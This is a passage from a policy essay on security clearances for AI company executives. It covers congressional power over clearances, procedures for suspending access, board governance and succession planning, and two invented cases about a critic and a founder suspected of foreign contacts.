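None of the three bills appears to have left committee. wtfvote.us' *A bill to protect integrity, fairness, and objectivity in decisions* lists no action on S. 1959 since its referral to the Senate Intelligence Committee on the day Warner introduced it. All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

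The Huang scandal has apparently drawn attention to China's access to AI chips rather than to vetting AI leaders. Lawmakers expected it to help bills that tighten that access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

### Whether Congress could bind the president

Congress already regulates clearances in detail. The Atomic Energy Act sets rules for access to nuclear weapons information. Other statutes bar agencies from granting clearances to current drug users and from punishing whistleblowers. Another statute, reproduced by GovInfo, makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for issuing "uniform and consistent policies" on who may qualify.

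Members of both parties also seem to believe that Congress can dictate the outcome of some kinds of clearance cases. In November 2025 Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, introduced the REVOKE Act with two House members. It would require the defence secretary to revoke the clearances of former military and civilian staff who lobby for entities associated with China, according to *Cornyn, Pfluger, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Safeguard Against Chinese Influence* (2025), from Cornyn's office. If Congress can require revocations, it can presumably also forbid retaliatory ones.

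A president would answer that the Constitution puts him in charge of military and diplomatic secrets. Courts usually approach conflicts between a president and a statute through Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). Jackson argued that a president who defies a statute can win only if the Constitution gives that power to him alone. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court let the president disregard a law on passports because only the president can recognise foreign governments.

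The president's control of secrets is less clearly exclusive, because Congress has long shared in it. *Egan* left room for Congress to act, and even the administration's lawyer has named Congress as a possible source of remedies. Congress can probably let judges hear claims of retaliation and require agencies to follow a fair procedure, but it probably cannot force a president to share a particular secret with someone he distrusts. A law that restored a critic's clearance after the president had personally revoked it would fall between these cases, and nobody can be confident how the Supreme Court would rule on it.

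Congress has clearer authority to protect jobs and contracts. It controls federal spending and can regulate companies, so it can forbid agencies to cancel a contract because a leader has lost access. Even if a president could still keep an executive out of every briefing, the exclusion would then do much less harm to the executive and the company.

The president would also have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. Supporters might do better to add the protections to the yearly defence or intelligence bill, which a president is more reluctant to veto.

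### Spies, sources and powerful founders

Suspending access immediately, before the hearing, largely answers the objection security officials will raise that a spy could keep stealing secrets while lawyers argue. But investigators sometimes want to watch a suspect without alerting them. A judge should be able to let investigators restrict access secretly and postpone the notice for 60 days at a time, if they show that notice would ruin the investigation.

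Much of the damage may happen before officials know of any danger. Inquisitr, citing the New York Times, reports that officials appear to have extended Jensen Huang's clearance in the past two years, and that the clearance partly overlapped with his affair. Even a quick hearing can't help if nobody has reported the relationship. AI leaders with clearances should sign a yearly statement of close foreign contacts, and officials should check it before extending a clearance.

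Protecting sources is harder. An informant inside a foreign intelligence service may be the only person who knew about a meeting, so even a vague summary of the evidence could get that informant killed. In such a case, the panel should be able to let officials withhold the summary and keep the suspension in force while a cleared advocate tests the evidence. As long as they withheld the summary, officials could not use that evidence to remove the leader from the company or publicly accuse the leader.

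Some founders may be too powerful for any of this to work. They can outvote their boards, and a president may want to protect them. After the Senate hearing, Trump told Fox News that lawmakers had been rough on Huang but that "we want to get him back into action", according to Inquisitr.

A removal order against a founder should also suspend the founder's right to vote for directors, as American banking law does for bankers whom regulators have banned. Officials who want to exempt a leader from an information restriction should have to send Congress a signed explanation within seven days. These rules would make it harder for a president to hide a decision not to enforce the law against a friend, though they would not prevent that decision.

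### What companies can do themselves

Companies can act without waiting for Congress. A company with classified contracts should have at least one deputy who already holds the right clearance and knows the work, because a newcomer would wait months for a clearance. The government won't sponsor an unlimited number of spare executives, so the deputy needs a real job on those contracts.

The board should have a security committee of directors who don't depend on the chief executive for their positions. The head of security should report to this committee, and any exception to the rules on model weights should require its approval. The committee should also receive the leader's reports of foreign contacts. Huang admitted that he did not tell Nvidia about his affair until he resigned. Brian Mast, who chairs one of the House committees that questioned Huang, said he knew "essentially nothing" about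 his clearance or his duty to report such relationships, according to Harrison Dupré. A yearly briefing from the security officer would give the next executive less excuse for not knowing these rules.

The board should have a succession plan for the day officials suspend the chief executive's clearance. Under the plan, a deputy would take over classified work, and the chief executive would keep the job and its pay unless someone proves misconduct. The employment contract should also state that losing a clearance does not by itself forfeit unvested shares, which would bring the chief executive's interests closer to the company's.

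Executives should write down any threat the same day and tell the security committee. The note would give a court or a congressional investigator evidence that rarely exists now, and would make it harder for an executive to yield without the board's knowledge.

Finally, a company can limit its dependence on classified work. Suppose it makes $100 million a month in profit, like the hypothetical Ashdown, and its classified contracts have two years left. If it would rather lose those contracts than its leader, and sees a 10 per cent chance that officials will act, refusing a $10 million demand is expected to cost less than meeting it as long as classified work is less than about 4 per cent of its business. A specialist defence company can't realistically stay under that limit. Other companies may reject the limit because classified work is useful or important to the country.

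Unclassified government work is also risky, as when Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Selling to several departments gives a company little protection against a president, who can give orders to all of them. Private and foreign customers offer more protection.

### Two invented cases

Suppose Congress has enacted the whole design. Helen Pruitt has a clean record and has just given her newspaper interview about AI weapons. A senior official asks the Energy Department to drop her from its testing work.

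Alan Tillery runs another AI company with large classified contracts and is a friend of the president. An informant reports that he has secretly met a foreign intelligence officer four times. Tillery has left the officer out of two yearly statements of foreign contacts.

| Day | Pruitt | Tillery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The department ends her access | Officials suspend his clearance, and a cleared deputy takes over classified work |
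| 5 | The department must give a reason that would apply to anyone in her post | He receives a summary that mentions unreported meetings abroad |
| 14 | A panel member finds no such reason and restores her access | A panel member reads the informant's report and upholds the suspension |
| 90 | The case is already over | The panel finds that he hid the meetings, and the agency revokes his clearance |

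Pruitt wins quickly because the department has no reason it can put in writing. The contract is still running, and any successor would need the same briefings. The intelligence committees also have a record of the official's request. If the department ignores the panel member, she can ask a judge to decide whether the interview caused her exclusion. Her job was never at risk, so her board has no reason to replace her.

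The AI company's leader would be less protected if the president personally excluded her, because the Supreme Court might hold that Congress cannot make him restore her access. She would still keep her job, and her company would keep its contracts under the deputy. The department could also wait for the testing contract to expire and choose another supplier. She could challenge that as retaliation but would have trouble proving it if the other supplier was cheaper.

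Tillery's friendship with the president doesn't delay the suspension, and any call from the White House goes on record. The advocate asks for a year of travel records, which confirm two of the meetings. Tillery says he thought the man was a trade official. Deliberately omitting a close foreign contact is enough to revoke a clearance, so the panel doesn't have to decide whether the man is a spy.

Removing Tillery from the company is harder, because the government must convince a judge that he knew whom he was meeting or that he helped the man obtain protected models. If only the informant can prove it, and officials won't risk exposing the informant, Tillery may keep his job. The rules on model weights still stop him from copying them by himself, and his board can dismiss him for lying about the meetings. But if he controls the board, he could go on running the company even though he may be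 working for a foreign government. That is the main security weakness of this design, and a clearance requirement would avoid it by giving officials the power to remove Pruitt too.
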